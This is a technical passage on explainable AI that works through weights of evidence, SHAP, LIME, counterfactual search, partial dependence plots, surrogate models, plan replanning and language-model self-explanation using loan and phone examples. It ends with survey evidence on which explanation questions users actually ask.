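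Suppose a phone in a trouser pocket has to tell sitting from standing. Its owner sits 40% of the time and stands 60%. The phone is lying flat, which happens with probability 0.5 when she sits and 0.1 when she stands. It also registers slight movement, with probability 0.3 when she sits and 0.6 when she stands. The products are

sitting: 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.060

standing: 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.036

so the probability of sitting is 0.060 / (0.060 + 0.036) = 0.625.

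The products are hard to use as an explanation because no factor has a share of the result that a user could read off. Dividing one product by the other and taking the natural logarithm turns the multiplication into addition:

log [P(sitting | inputs) / P(standing | inputs)] = log [P(sitting) / P(standing)] + Σ log [P(input | sitting) / P(input | standing)]

The left side is the log odds of sitting against standing. Each term in the sum on the right is the weight of evidence of one input:

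| Term | Calculation | Value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prior | log (0.4 / 0.6) | −0.405 |
| Phone lies flat | log (0.5 / 0.1) | +1.609 |
| Slight movement | log (0.3 / 0.6) | −0.693 |
| Total | | +0.511 |

A positive total means sitting is more likely. Converting it back gives 1 / (1 + e^−0.511) = 0.625, the same probability as before. The Why answer is that the phone's position outweighed both the movement and the owner's general habit of standing. The Why Not answer for standing is the same, with the signs reversed.

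An interface that leaves out the prior would display evidence adding up to +0.916, which corresponds to a probability of 0.71 instead of 0.625. But when Alvarez-Melis, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability*, tested a tool based on weights of evidence with ten machine-learning practitioners, seven struggled to understand and use prior probabilities in the tutorial. They could still answer questions for which the priors mattered, perhaps because the tool displayed them. Some participants also confused a negative weight with a negative input value, and two gave wrong answers as a result.

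With three or more outputs, a Why Not question still compares two of them, so the formula is unchanged, but a Why question has no single alternative to put in the denominator. One solution is to average the log ratios over all the alternatives, which reduces to the log odds when there are only two outputs. The average can give a large weight to evidence of little interest to the user. If the third activity is cycling, an input that rules out cycling may get the longest bar in the chart, even though the close decision was between sitting and standing.

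Another solution is to compare the output with all the alternatives combined. Orange, a data-analysis program, charts each input's contribution in log odds and calculates the probability of the chosen class against all the others. Since it does this separately for each class, the probabilities may not add up to 1 unless the user normalizes them.

Alvarez-Melis and colleagues proposed ruling out alternatives in steps, each comparing two groups. In their example, a medical program first shows the evidence for viral over bacterial diseases, then for flu over the other viral diseases. If each step roughly halved the remaining classes, 1,000 classes would take about ten steps, which is manageable but not quick.

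Weights of evidence are still in use. *An Efficient Shapley Value Computation for the Naive Bayes Classifier* (2023) lists them among the most widely used measures of an input's importance for naive Bayes, and *Assessing Alignment and Stability of Feature Importance Explanations via Weight of Evidence* (2026) uses them as a benchmark for other explanations. Their main attraction for naive Bayes is that they describe the model's arithmetic exactly, so they also reproduce its mistakes. If two sensors measure nearly the same thing, the model counts the evidence twice, and the chart shows one reason as two separate ones.

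### Hidden Markov models

A hidden Markov model can use a sequence of sensor readings to infer activities that the sensors cannot observe directly, such as cooking and eating. It assigns a probability to moving from each activity to the next. Comparing two possible sequences of activities gives a sum of logarithms, with one term for the starting activity, one for each transition and one for each reading. A Why answer can therefore include earlier activities, such as when the model classifies someone as eating partly because she was probably cooking ten minutes before. The number of terms makes the sum hard to explain, since 14 sensors over 20 steps give 280 terms for the readings and 20 more for the starting activity and the transitions. The terms can be added up by sensor, but this hides when each reading mattered, or by time, but then the user cannot see which sensor was responsible.

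### How To with numeric inputs

How To questions are straightforward to answer for rules and trees because their conditions, such as "noise below 40 decibels", already cover ranges of values. A naive Bayes classifier stores no such thresholds, so the direct method is to try combinations of input values and keep those that give the chosen output.

In the sitting example, that takes four calculations:

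| Phone | Slight movement | Probability of sitting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flat | Yes | 0.625 |
| Flat | No | 0.854 |
| Upright | Yes | 0.156 |
| Upright | No | 0.393 |

The complete How To answer is that the phone must lie flat, whatever the movement.

With numeric inputs, the number of combinations quickly becomes too large to check. If a program divides each input into 20 steps, six inputs give 64 million combinations, which take about a minute to check at a million per second. Ten inputs give about ten trillion, which would take nearly four months. Even then, the resulting list would be too long for anyone to read, and it would miss any boundary that falls between two steps.

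The toolkit narrows the search by combining How To with What If. The user fixes some of the inputs and asks what the others must be to produce the chosen output. If she fixes nine of the ten inputs, the program has only 20 values to try. In the small example, she can specify slight movement and learn that the phone must lie flat. If she specifies that the phone is upright, she learns that no amount of movement leads to "sitting".

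This works well if the user already knows which inputs she can change. It helps less if she doesn't, because she can't tell from an answer of "impossible" which of her fixed values is preventing the result. *ReasonX* (2026), a system for decision trees, similarly lets a user leave part of the input unspecified and ask for contrastive examples that satisfy her constraints.

Listing every solution is much harder than finding one. In a two-class naive Bayes model, each input contributes separately to the total, so a program can calculate how much changing each input would help and start with the change that helps most. The same property makes short Why answers quick to compute. Marques-Silva, Gerspacher and colleagues showed that a program can find one minimal set of inputs sufficient for a naive Bayes output in log-linear time, about as long as it takes to sort the inputs. Later work on How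 To questions mostly looks for one nearby solution. *On the computation of counterfactual explanations* (2019) reviews efficient methods for this that use the internals of particular kinds of model.

### Shortening long answers

The toolkit's reducers shorten an answer after the explainer has computed it. They can remove whole reasons or conditions within a reason. The amount of harm this causes depends on the question.

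A How To answer remains correct if a reducer removes one of the alternatives, but not if it removes a condition from an alternative. For example, having a free calendar and the ringer on is enough to be available, so the answer can omit the rule for family members. It can't omit the ringer condition, because a free calendar doesn't make someone available when the ringer is off.

A Why answer can mislead in both cases. If the colleague learns only that the employee has a meeting and the room is not quiet, he may wait for the talking to stop, but she will still be unavailable to him. The shorter answer "She has a meeting" suggests that a meeting always makes her unavailable, although a relative can reach her when the room is quiet.

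*Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) describes probabilistic explanations, which can be much shorter than exact ones because they allow a small probability that the output changes among cases matching the stated reason. The share of matching cases that keep the output is called the precision. In *Provably Precise, Succinct and Efficient Explanations for Decision Trees* (2022), the average explanation on a spam data set shrank from ten inputs to five with a precision above 0.95. *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* (2022) shortened explanations for naive Bayes classifiers to target lengths of nine, seven and four inputs. Exact explanations had averaged 12 inputs on two of its data sets.

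High precision can still hide a problem for particular users. Suppose one request in ten comes from the employee's family and the room is quiet half the time, regardless of who is asking. "She has a meeting" is then a sufficient reason for 95% of the requests made during meetings, but for only half of those from her family.

For weights of evidence, the obvious method is to show only the largest. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues mention the statistician I. J. Good's rule of thumb of displaying weights whose size exceeds 2. In natural logarithms, that rule would leave the sitting example with no explanation, since its largest weight is 1.609. Small weights can also decide the output together. Ten inputs at −0.2 each outweigh one at +1.5, but a chart of the largest weight would show only evidence against the output. A bar labelled "all other inputs" would solve this and add only one line.

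### Models the toolkit did not cover

The toolkit had no explainers for support vector machines, neural networks or random forests. The existing procedures cannot be applied unchanged to a random forest, which combines the outputs of many decision trees. An input follows one path in every tree, so a forest of 100 trees would return 100 paths for a single Why question. A developer could write a new explainer for such a model, though Inputs, Outputs, What and What If would work without one. The other four types need methods designed for models whose internal steps are too numerous or too obscure to serve as reasons.

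## Matching question types to current explanation methods

Most current explanation methods run a model on many altered inputs, or search its past cases, and summarize the results without examining the model's internal steps. The kind of summary differs by method, so the designer has to work out which questions each one can answer.

### Two mappings

The 2020 mapping from which Liao and colleagues built the XAI Question Bank groups methods by what the user gets to see, whatever the algorithm:

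| What the user sees | Question types |
| --- | --- |
| Importance of each feature to the whole model | How |
| A decision tree or rules approximating the whole model | How, Why, Why not, What if |
| Importance of each feature to one output | Why |
| Rules or a tree path that guarantee one output | Why, How to still be this |
| The output as one feature changes | What if, How to be that, How to still be this |
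| Features whose change would alter the output | Why, Why not, How to be that |
| Similar or typical cases with the same output | Why, How to still be this |
| Slightly different cases with another output | Why, Why not, How to be that |

Some of these matches hold only for some cases. For instance, a decision tree that approximates the whole model can answer a Why question about a single case only if the tree and the model agree on that case.

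Liao and Varshney (2022), in *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)*, reversed the mapping so that a designer could look up a question and find a method. They took their examples from open-source toolkits.

A small loan model shows how the answers differ. Suppose that a lender scores applications with the formula

score = 2 × income − 3 × missed payments + years as a customer − 6

where income is in tens of thousands of pounds, and approves the loan if the score is 0 or more. An applicant earns £40,000, has missed two payments and has been a customer for three years. Her score is 8 − 6 + 3 − 6 = −1, so the lender declines. The average applicant earns £50,000, has missed one payment, has been a customer for four years and scores 5.

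The middle column below follows Liao and Varshney:

| Question type | Example methods | Answer for the applicant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How | Tree surrogates, global feature importance, partial dependence plots | Income and years as a customer raise the score; missed payments lower it |
| Why | LIME, SHAP, anchors, similar cases | Compared with the average applicant, she loses 3 points for missed payments, 2 for income and 1 for years |
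| Why Not | CEM, counterfactuals, typical cases with the other output | She is one point short of approval, which another year as a customer would have given her |
| How to Be That | CEM, counterfactuals, DiCE | One more year as a customer, or £5,000 more income |
| How to Still Be This | CEM, anchors | The lender would still decline at any income below £45,000 |
| What If | Partial dependence plots, ALE, ICE | At £43,000 she would score −0.4, and the lender would still decline |

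The remaining categories of the Question Bank are Performance, Output and Data (Liao and Varshney's name for Input). Designers answer questions in these categories mainly with test results and documentation. Liao and Varshney's Performance category also includes the uncertainty of each prediction, which brings back Lim and Dey's Certainty type.

The mappings disagree in places. The 2020 version lists surrogate trees under four question types, but the later one lists them only under How. Mohseni and colleagues list feature attribution as a common technique for both Why and Why-not, while Liao and colleagues list it only for Why. Such differences are hard to avoid because users with different questions want to draw different conclusions from the numbers a method computes.

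### Why: SHAP and LIME

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which divides the difference between one output and the average output among the features. It starts from the average score, 5, and reveals the applicant's features one at a time. Revealing her income lowers the expected score to 3, her missed payments lower it to 0, and her years as a customer lower it to −1. The attributions are these changes of −2, −3 and −1. For a linear formula with independent features, each change is the feature's weight times its value's difference from the feature's average, and the order doesn't matter.

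In other models the order matters, so SHAP averages each feature's step over all possible orders. This happens in the loan example if one explains the decision (1 for approve, 0 for decline) instead of the score. If the program fills in the unrevealed features from the average applicant, the lender would approve with any one or two of the applicant's own values and decline only with all three. The last feature revealed therefore gets the whole change of −1. Each feature comes last in two of the six orders, so each averages −1/3. Missed payments thus count the same as years in the explanation of the decision, although they count three times as much in the explanation of the score.

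The number of feature combinations doubles with each added feature and passes a billion at 30. Lundberg and Lee's general-purpose version, Kernel SHAP, therefore runs the model on a sample of combinations and estimates the attributions by weighted linear regression.

Lundberg and Lee proved that only one set of attributions meets three conditions. The attributions must add up to the output, a missing feature must get zero, and a feature must not lose credit when the model changes so that the feature contributes more. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that this proof assumes a rule for what the model returns when some features are missing, and that the choice of rule matters. For example, a branch in a poorer area might compare the applicant with its own average customer, who earns £30,000, has missed two payments, has been there three years and scores −3. Her attributions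 would then be +2 for income and 0 for everything else. The lender would still decline her, but a chart meant to explain why would show only her income, which counted in her favour.

LIME, from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, fits a simple model around one case:

1. Make altered copies of the input, for example by deleting random words from a text or greying out patches of an image.
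2. Run the model on each copy.
3. Give more weight to copies that are closer to the original.
4. Choose a limited number of features and fit a linear model to the weighted results.
5. Show the linear model's weights as the explanation.

In Ribeiro and colleagues' medical example, a doctor sees "sneeze" and "headache" in green as evidence for flu and "no fatigue" in red as evidence against it. Such a display can also reveal flaws in a classifier. In their test on newsgroup posts, a classifier told posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy, but LIME's top words for one post included "Posting", "Host" and "Re". A developer could see from these words that the classifier had learned from message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, almost all of them about atheism.

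If LIME varied the loan applicant's numbers slightly, its linear fit to the score would recover the formula's weights of +2 for income, −3 for missed payments and +1 for years. The weight for income is positive, although its SHAP value was negative, because the weight is the effect of earning another £10,000 and the SHAP value is the effect of earning £10,000 less than average. An interface could label either number "contribution of income", and the user couldn't tell which one she was seeing.

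A linear fit can be poor even close to the case. Ribeiro and colleagues note that a program can measure how well the fit matches the model on altered copies of the case and report the result to the user.

### Why an attribution does not show what to change

One more year as a customer would bring the applicant's score to 0, and the lender would approve the loan. But if she sees −3 for missed payments, −2 for income and −1 for years as a customer, she will probably conclude that her time as a customer hardly mattered. These attributions account for the six-point gap between her and the average applicant, who scores five points above the threshold. She needs only one more point for approval, and a change in any of the three features could add it.

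She could work this out if she also knew the average values and the threshold. She is one year below average and loses one point for it, so each year is worth one point. But the chart shows neither figure, and dividing points by years works only because the formula is linear.

Missing figures like these help explain why Lim and colleagues (2019) knew of no attribution method for predicting and controlling a system. Later proofs suggest that a better algorithm of the same kind would not have helped. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) studies methods, such as SHAP, that are complete (the attributions add up to the difference from a baseline) and linear (the attributions for a sum of two models are the sums of their attributions). If the class of models is moderately rich, as neural networks easily are, such a method can do no better than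 random guessing at inferring how the model behaves, including what a person could change to get a better decision. The theorem does not establish how often this happens. Bilodeau and colleagues also found that running the model repeatedly can work better, once it is clear what the user wants to know.

*Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (2022) proves a related limit. An attribution method is robust if small changes in the input lead to only small changes in the explanation, and no robust method can always point towards a better decision. Suppose a lender approves unsecured loans of up to £10,000 and loans of £20,000 or more secured on a house, but nothing in between. Someone asking for £14,000 should ask for less, and someone asking for £16,000 should ask for more. If the attribution for loan size changes smoothly from negative to positive between them,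 it must pass through zero, and an applicant at that point gets no advice. The result also covers counterfactual explanations, which avoid the zero by jumping from one direction to the other, so that two nearly identical applicants get opposite advice. That is probably the lesser fault for people who want a loan, since both pieces of advice would work.

### How to Be That: counterfactual search

A counterfactual search aims at the threshold directly. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed finding an altered input *x′* that makes this sum as small as possible:

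λ (*f*(*x′*) − *y′*)² + *d*(*x*, *x′*)

Here *y′* is the output the user wants, *d* measures how far *x′* is from her actual input *x*, and λ sets the weight on reaching *y′*. The program solves for *x′*, then raises λ and solves again until the output is close enough to *y′*. It repeats this from several random starting points, keeps the best result, and can offer the others as alternatives. The user sees a sentence such as "If your income had been £45,000, you would have been offered a loan."

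For *d*, Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing the change in each feature by how much that feature typically varies (its median absolute deviation) and adding up the results. This tends to produce answers that change only a few features. It also means that the recommended change depends on the other customers. If income typically varies by £10,000 and missed payments by one, the applicant's options have these distances:

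| Change | If years typically vary by 1 | If years typically vary by 4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| £5,000 more income | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| One fewer missed payment | 1 | 1 |
| One more year as a customer | 1 | 0.25 |

If two banks used the same formula to approve loans, the search would recommend a higher income at the bank whose customers joined at about the same time, and another year as a customer at the bank whose customers joined at more varied times.

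Wachter and colleagues showed how the choice of distance affects the results, using a small network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade average, entrance exam score and race. They searched for changes that would bring each student's prediction to the average. With ordinary squared distances, one student would have needed to raise his grade average from 2.7 to 8.4. With their recommended distance, his grade average stayed the same and his exam score had to rise from 18.3 to 34.9. The search also produced values for race such as 0.3, until they forced it to be 0 or 1. In the loan example, a search without that kind of restriction might recommend reducing the number of missed payments by a fraction, such as a third.

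For both black students in the example, the counterfactual changed their race to white, which showed that the network's predictions depended on race. But a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged is no evidence that race was irrelevant, because it describes only one of the ways to change the output.

A close counterfactual may still be useless. The applicant cannot undo a missed payment, and for images the closest change may be too small to see. DiCE, the program presented in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations* (Mothilal, Sharma and Tan, 2019), therefore searches for several counterfactuals that are close to the input but different from one another. The applicant could then choose between earning £5,000 more and waiting a year. Newer work such as *Diversified and Perceptible Counterfactual Examples Leveraging Expert Knowledge* (2026) still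 defines a good counterfactual as one that is close to the input and, often, changes few features.

Other features may change along with the one the advice mentions, as with the cancelled meeting in the phone example. If the applicant misses another payment during the year, her score will be −3, and the lender will decline her again.

### What If and How: curves and surrogates

Running a model once answers one What If question, but plotting its outputs over a range of values for one feature answers many. *Peeking Inside the Black Box* (Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues, 2013) describes two such plots. An individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve shows how the output for one case changes as one feature varies and the others stay fixed. A partial dependence plot shows the average of these curves over every case in the data.

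A partial dependence plot shows an average, which can hide an effect that matters to one person. The applicant's own ICE curve for years as a customer starts at a loan score of −4 and reaches 0 at four years, so time as a customer can affect this applicant's decision. The partial dependence plot starts at 1 for a new customer and rises by one point a year. Since it never falls below 0, it suggests that time as a customer can't affect the decision.

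The two lines in this example have the same slope, but a feature can also have opposite effects in different cases. Goldstein and colleagues simulated 1,000 cases in which a feature raised the output in about half and lowered it just as steeply in the rest. The partial dependence plot was nearly flat, as if the feature had no effect, while the ICE curves formed a clear cross. They found a milder version in Boston house-price data. The average predicted price hardly changed with the age of the homes, but it rose with age in areas where homes had many rooms and fell where they had few. *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026) also warns that a partial dependence plot shows only the mean trend.

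A single curve also shows why the mapping from methods to questions is many-to-many. On the applicant's ICE curve for income, the height at £43,000 answers What If. The point where the curve reaches 0, at £45,000, answers How to Be That. The stretch below 0 answers How to Still Be This. If other applicants' curves have the same slope, that slope also partly answers How. Each reading needs different labels, so a curve displayed without a threshold line answers only some of these questions.

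A surrogate answers How questions by replacing the model with one that people can read. The program runs the model on many inputs, records the outputs, and trains a small decision tree or set of rules to reproduce them. The share of cases on which the two agree measures how closely the copy matches the model. Suppose a surrogate for the loan model contains the rule "decline if the applicant has missed two or more payments and earns less than £45,000". The rule gives the right output for the applicant now, but after another year as a customer she would qualify for the loan, and the rule would still decline her. A tree this small can therefore summarise the lender's policy fairly but still give her bad advice about how to get the loan.

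If an interface uses a different method for each question, the answers can also contradict one another. In *Scientific Theory of a Black-Box*, Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2026) address this by deriving every answer from one set of rules. They tested the idea on a network that predicts the age class of abalone, a kind of shellfish, from body measurements. For each recorded case, LIME picks up to three important features, and the program places the case in a box, which is a range of values for those features that all share one output. If a new case contradicts the boxes, the program rebuilds them until they match the network on every recorded case. After 4,177 cases, it needed only 20 boxes. The program uses the box around a case to answer Why, the nearest box with a different output to answer How to Be That, and a map of all the cases to answer How.

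The rules may not hold for inputs that the program has not yet recorded. The nearest box also always uses the same features as the original one, so the advice cannot include a feature that LIME left out as unimportant, even if that feature, such as the applicant's years as a customer, is the easiest to change.

### Similar cases and permitted changes

An interface can also answer with past cases instead of features. The program uses a measure of similarity to find the nearest cases with the output in question. For Why, the applicant might see someone with the same income, missed payments and two years as a customer, whose application the lender also declined. For How to Be That, she might see someone who got the loan after four years as a customer but otherwise matched her.

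For Why Not questions, Liao and Varshney suggest showing typical cases that had the other output, chosen with ProtoDash, which selects a few representative examples from the data. A typical successful applicant might earn £60,000, have no missed payments and have been a customer for five years. This example gives a fair picture of who gets loans, but it differs from the applicant on every feature and makes it look as if she must change much more than she needs to. Mohseni and colleagues also warn that examples can mislead if the training data are unevenly distributed. If the lender has few customers earning £40,000, the most similar case may not be very similar.

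How to Still Be This calls for a range or a rule. Each range holds only if everything else stays the same. With £3,000 more income the applicant would score −0.4, and with another six months as a customer she would score −0.5, so the lender would decline either way. With both she would score 0.1, and the lender would approve. A rule avoids this problem by stating the conditions together. In this case, the lender always refuses applicants with an income of at most £40,000, at least two missed payments and at most three years as a customer. If any one of these conditions were dropped, the rule would cover some applicants whom the lender would approve.

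### Why Not needs a foil from the user

Liao and Varshney distinguish Why Not from How to Be That by the user's purpose. Only an answer to How to Be That must be limited to small changes the user can make. For example, "You missed two payments" may be a good answer to an applicant's Why Not question, but it doesn't give the applicant anything to do.

Both questions need a foil, and the methods take it as an input. In Wachter and colleagues' search, someone has to set the target *y′* first. LIME explains each possible output separately, so someone has to choose which output to explain. If a loan model has two outputs, there is only one possible foil. But suppose the lender sends applications that score at least −0.5 but less than 0 to a member of staff. The applicant might be asking why nobody reviewed her case, which she would have needed another £2,500 of income to get, or why she didn't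 get the loan, which would have required another £5,000.

A model gives each output a score or a probability, so an interface could guess that the user expected the second-ranked output and use it as the foil. But people often ask Why Not because the model has made a mistake, and in those cases the model may have ranked the output they expected near the bottom.

### Why not this action: replanning

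Automated planning handles the foil differently. A planner is a program that receives a list of possible actions, a starting situation and a goal, and returns a sequence of actions. Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, answer a question about a plan in four steps:

1. The user asks why the plan contains action A rather than B.
2. The system turns her suggestion into a constraint, such as "A must not occur" or "B must come before C".
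3. It adds the constraint to the planning problem, and the same planner solves the new problem.
4. The user compares the two plans, and can add further constraints.

In one example, two robots, Tom and Jerry, move pallets between shelves in a warehouse. The planner finds the shortest possible plan, which takes about 20 units of time. When a user asks why Jerry drives from shelf 4 to shelf 5, the system forbids that move and plans again. If Jerry still has to deliver the pallet, the only other route takes 16 units of driving instead of 9. The answer to "why not another way?" is therefore a complete alternative plan and the time it takes.

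In planning, the program can keep the starting situation fixed and impose the foil on the output. This works because a planner has an explicit measure of what makes one plan better than another. Forcing the loan model to return "approve" would reveal nothing, since there is no second plan to inspect. For a classifier, the program has to keep the model unchanged and look for an input that leads to the foil.

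The user's question may even lead to a better plan than the original, because planners often stop before they find the best solution. If the planner returns no plan, the user's suggestion may be impossible, or the planner may have run out of time. The method doesn't explain how the planner searched, and it only handles suggestions that use actions and objects the planner already has.

Krarup and colleagues showed 15 participants three planning scenarios and collected 168 questions about the plans. Of these, 157 were why-questions, and the researchers classified about 90% of all 168 as contrastive questions about a specific decision. The largest group, 75 questions, asked why an action was in the plan "rather than not being used". One can read any plain question about an action that way, so the 90% is weaker evidence for contrast than it appears. Another 35 questions were contrastive in a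 stricter sense because they compared one action with a different one.

### Language models that explain themselves

A language model can respond to every question type in fluent prose, including questions about its own output. However, its explanation may not be faithful, meaning that it may not describe what led to the output. The model generates the explanation the same way it generates any other text and has no separate record of its computation to draw on.

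An interface can answer a What If question about a language model either by changing the prompt and rerunning the model or by asking the model what it would have said. Rerunning shows the model's actual behaviour, though it takes several runs if the outputs vary. The model's reply about what it would have said is only a prediction and may be wrong.

*LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) tested such predictions by asking language models for counterfactuals to their own decisions. A good counterfactual is valid, meaning that the altered input changes the model's answer, and minimal, meaning that no smaller change would do so. The models could not manage both, and there was a trade-off between the two. By default, they gave valid but trivial counterfactuals. For example, a model that had declined the loan application might say that it would have approved an applicant with an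 income of £200,000 and no missed payments, which is true but useless to someone who is £5,000 short. An answer of £42,000 would sound much more helpful, but it might be invalid, and the applicant could reach that income and be declined again.

To find the smallest change, a model would have to predict its own answer to each altered input. The study attributed part of the problem to the models not doing this unprompted. Explicitly instructing them to do so brought no significant improvement.

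These results also bear on why questions. When a model writes "I declined because of the missed payments", the statement implies that the decision depended on them. If the model cannot predict its own decisions on altered inputs, its stated reasons deserve little trust until they are checked, although a wrong prediction does not prove that a stated reason had no influence. A designer can test the reason by removing the missed payments from the input and running the model again. She can also change something the explanation left out, such as the applicant's name. If the decision changes, the explanation was at best incomplete.

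AI companies have released much stronger models since the 2025 study, and these may predict their own answers better. An interface can avoid relying on those predictions by running the model on every proposed counterfactual and showing the user only those that change the decision. It can then try smaller changes in the same direction until the decision changes back, which would bring the £200,000 in the example down to a figure the applicant could use.

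## Surveys of what people ask

Designers who can compute an answer to every question type still need to know which questions users will ask. Lim and Dey ran two surveys on this in 2009. In one, people wrote down whatever they wanted to know about an application, and Lim and Dey derived the hierarchy of question types from the responses. In the other, people saw a ready-made question with its answer and rated it. The results differed greatly for some types, above all for What If.

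### Questions people thought of themselves

In the open survey, 250 people judged scenarios from four context-aware applications and wrote what they wanted to know:

| What people wanted | Share |
| --- | --- |
| Any information | 72.5% |
| Why | 19.0% |
| How | 13.4% |
| Control | 10.0% |
| Why Not | 8.2% |
| Certainty | 1.7% |
| What If | 0.5% |

People wanted no information in more than a quarter of cases. When they did want some, Why was the most common of these question types, but it came up only about a quarter of the time. Control, the wish to know how to change what the application does, was more common than Why Not, although the later XAI Question Bank had no category for Control.

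These are probably percentages of scenario judgements rather than of people, since 19.0% of 250 people would be 47.5. Either way, the What If figure must be based on very few answers.

Demand for explanations also depended on the scenario. People were more likely to ask why when an application had behaved inappropriately, which fits Miller's view that explanations start from a failed expectation. They also wanted more information when the situation was critical or the application relied on outside data. In the phone example, the owner may not care why a message about dinner was held back, but she will if the message was from her sister at a hospital. And if the phone went silent because of a colleague's shared calendar, she can't find the mistake by checking her own.

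### Questions people were offered

In the other survey, Lim and Dey offered each of 610 people one type of question with an answer. Those offered What If rated its importance at 5.15 on average on a 7-point scale, although almost nobody had thought of it in the open survey.

The 0.5% measures how often people came up with a What If question, while the 5.15 measures how important the question seemed to people who had just read one. Each person saw only one question type, so nobody had to choose between What If and Why, and it is easy to rate a feature highly when you give up nothing to get it. The 5.15 therefore doesn't mean that people would use What If often. They might still have a use for it despite the 0.5%, because few people in 2009 had owned a device that could answer such a question, so they had little reason to think of asking one.

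A small study of ChatGPT users suggests that people overlook useful questions. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), 16 people used ChatGPT to answer three factual questions each, then repeated the tasks with example prompts. The first time, they rarely asked for sources, and ChatGPT gave them in only 17 of 48 cases. After seeing the examples, they asked more often and got sources in 30 of 47 cases. Part of the increase may come from doing the task twice, since someone who already has an answer has more reason to check it. Asking for sources was still useful, since people answered correctly in 11 cases where ChatGPT had given a wrong answer, and in seven of those they had checked sources.

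Some people also find it hard to put a question into words. In a pilot of a chat interface for explaining plans, described in *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (2026), lay users often struggled to formulate questions and asked only a narrow range. The designers added a component that suggests questions. When someone doesn't ask What If in an open survey, researchers can't tell whether that person has no interest in the question or doesn't know how to ask it.

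Offering people a list has a similar effect to offering them a single question. *XAIR* (2023) surveyed 506 people about augmented-reality glasses. The respondents looked at pictures and descriptions of five situations, such as getting a podcast recommendation on the drive to work, and picked the types of explanation they found useful. Input/Output came first at 41.5%, followed by How (37.1%), Why/Why-Not (31.6%) and Certainty (30.6%). Certainty had come up in only 1.7% of the answers to Lim and Dey's open survey. The applications were different, but that probably doesn't explain most of the eighteenfold gap.

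### The valley of expectation

In the rating survey, people who got a Why answer were less satisfied than people who got no answer, by 0.36. This result counts against putting a Why button in every interface.

The "valley of expectation" is a dip in satisfaction when users get a brief answer instead of none. A user who gets no answer has nothing to judge, but a brief answer leads her to expect a proper account and then doesn't give her one. Her satisfaction falls, and it would take a fuller answer to raise it again. This is plausible, but the survey can't confirm that fuller answers restore satisfaction, because no participant received a series of increasingly full answers.

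The answers may also have been clear, and people may have disliked what they learned. A phone's owner would have good reason to be less satisfied after learning that it held back an urgent message because it mistook a television for voices in the room. In that case, the lower rating would be a sign that the explanation had worked. Satisfaction is also different from understanding, and Why answers have done better in experiments that tested understanding.

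### Question counts from other domains

Later researchers collected questions about other kinds of system, and the order of the types changed from one collection to the next.

In *Toward Foraging for Understanding of StarCraft Agents*, Penney, Dodge and colleagues (2017) asked ten pairs of experienced players to watch a recorded match of StarCraft II, a fast strategy game in which two players build bases and armies. The pairs had to work out how one player made decisions. The researchers told them that this player was an AI with some flaws, although both players were human professionals. Partners asked each other 202 questions, 148 of which were What questions.

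A companion study, *How the Experts Do It* (2017), looked at professional StarCraft commentators, who answer questions that their audience might have but cannot ask. Of 1,024 explanations, 595 answered What questions and only 27 answered Why questions.

In the planning study by Krarup and colleagues, by contrast, almost all of the questions were "why" questions, with only six "what" questions and five "how" questions.

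Kuźba and Biecek (2020), in *What Would You Ask the Machine Learning Model?*, built a chatbot that answered questions about a model predicting who survived the sinking of the Titanic. Users could enter an age, sex and ticket class, see their predicted chance of survival, and ask about it. Kuźba and Biecek counted how many of 621 conversations from two weeks of use contained each kind of question.

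*Investigating Explainability of Generative AI for Code through Scenario-based Design* (2022) describes nine workshops in which 43 employees of a technology company listed what they would want to know about models that write, complete or translate code.

In *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?*, Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues (2025) gathered the largest collection, 1,893 questions about household robots. The questions came from 100 people who watched short videos of robots doing chores or read reports of a robot's day.

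| Collection | Most common kind | Why and Why Not | What If |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Context-aware applications (Lim and Dey, open survey) | Why | 19.0% and 8.2% | 0.5% |
| StarCraft viewers (Penney and colleagues) | What, 73% | 10% | – |
| StarCraft commentators (*How the Experts Do It*) | What, 58% | 3% | – |
| Plans (Krarup and colleagues) | Why, 93% | 93% | – |
| Titanic chatbot (Kuźba and Biecek) | Why, 12% of conversations | 12% | 12% |
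| Models for code (*Investigating Explainability of Generative AI for Code*) | Input, about 16% | Seventh of 11 categories | Last of 11 |
| Household robots (Wachowiak and colleagues) | Details of the task, 21.4% | 9.8% | 4.1% |

A dash means the researchers had no What If category. Most percentages are shares of all questions or explanations, but the chatbot figures are shares of conversations, which could contain several kinds of question or none.

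### What people could already see

People don't need to ask about what they can already see. The clearest evidence comes from the robot study, which used both text and video. Readers of a written report might learn only that the robot had cleaned the dishes in the kitchen, whereas viewers of a video saw how it did so. Details of the task accounted for 36% of questions about the texts and 16% of questions about the videos. The texts and videos also covered different chores, so the format may not explain the whole difference, but its direction is plausible. A phone's log of the messages it has held back is much closer to the written report than to the video.

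StarCraft viewers couldn't keep up with the match because professional players often make several hundred actions a minute and much of the information is hidden until the viewer clicks on something. One pair of viewers needed seven steps to find out whether a player was "building any new stuff". About 15% of the What questions were about hidden details like this one, and another 10% were about earlier events, such as when a player had started a certain building. Penney and colleagues concluded that viewers in this domain might want explanations of the state of the game more than any other kind. A better display might remove the need for many of those questions.

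In the planning study, by contrast, participants watched an animation of the whole plan and rewatched it until they had no more questions. By then they knew what had happened, so it isn't surprising that they mostly asked why.

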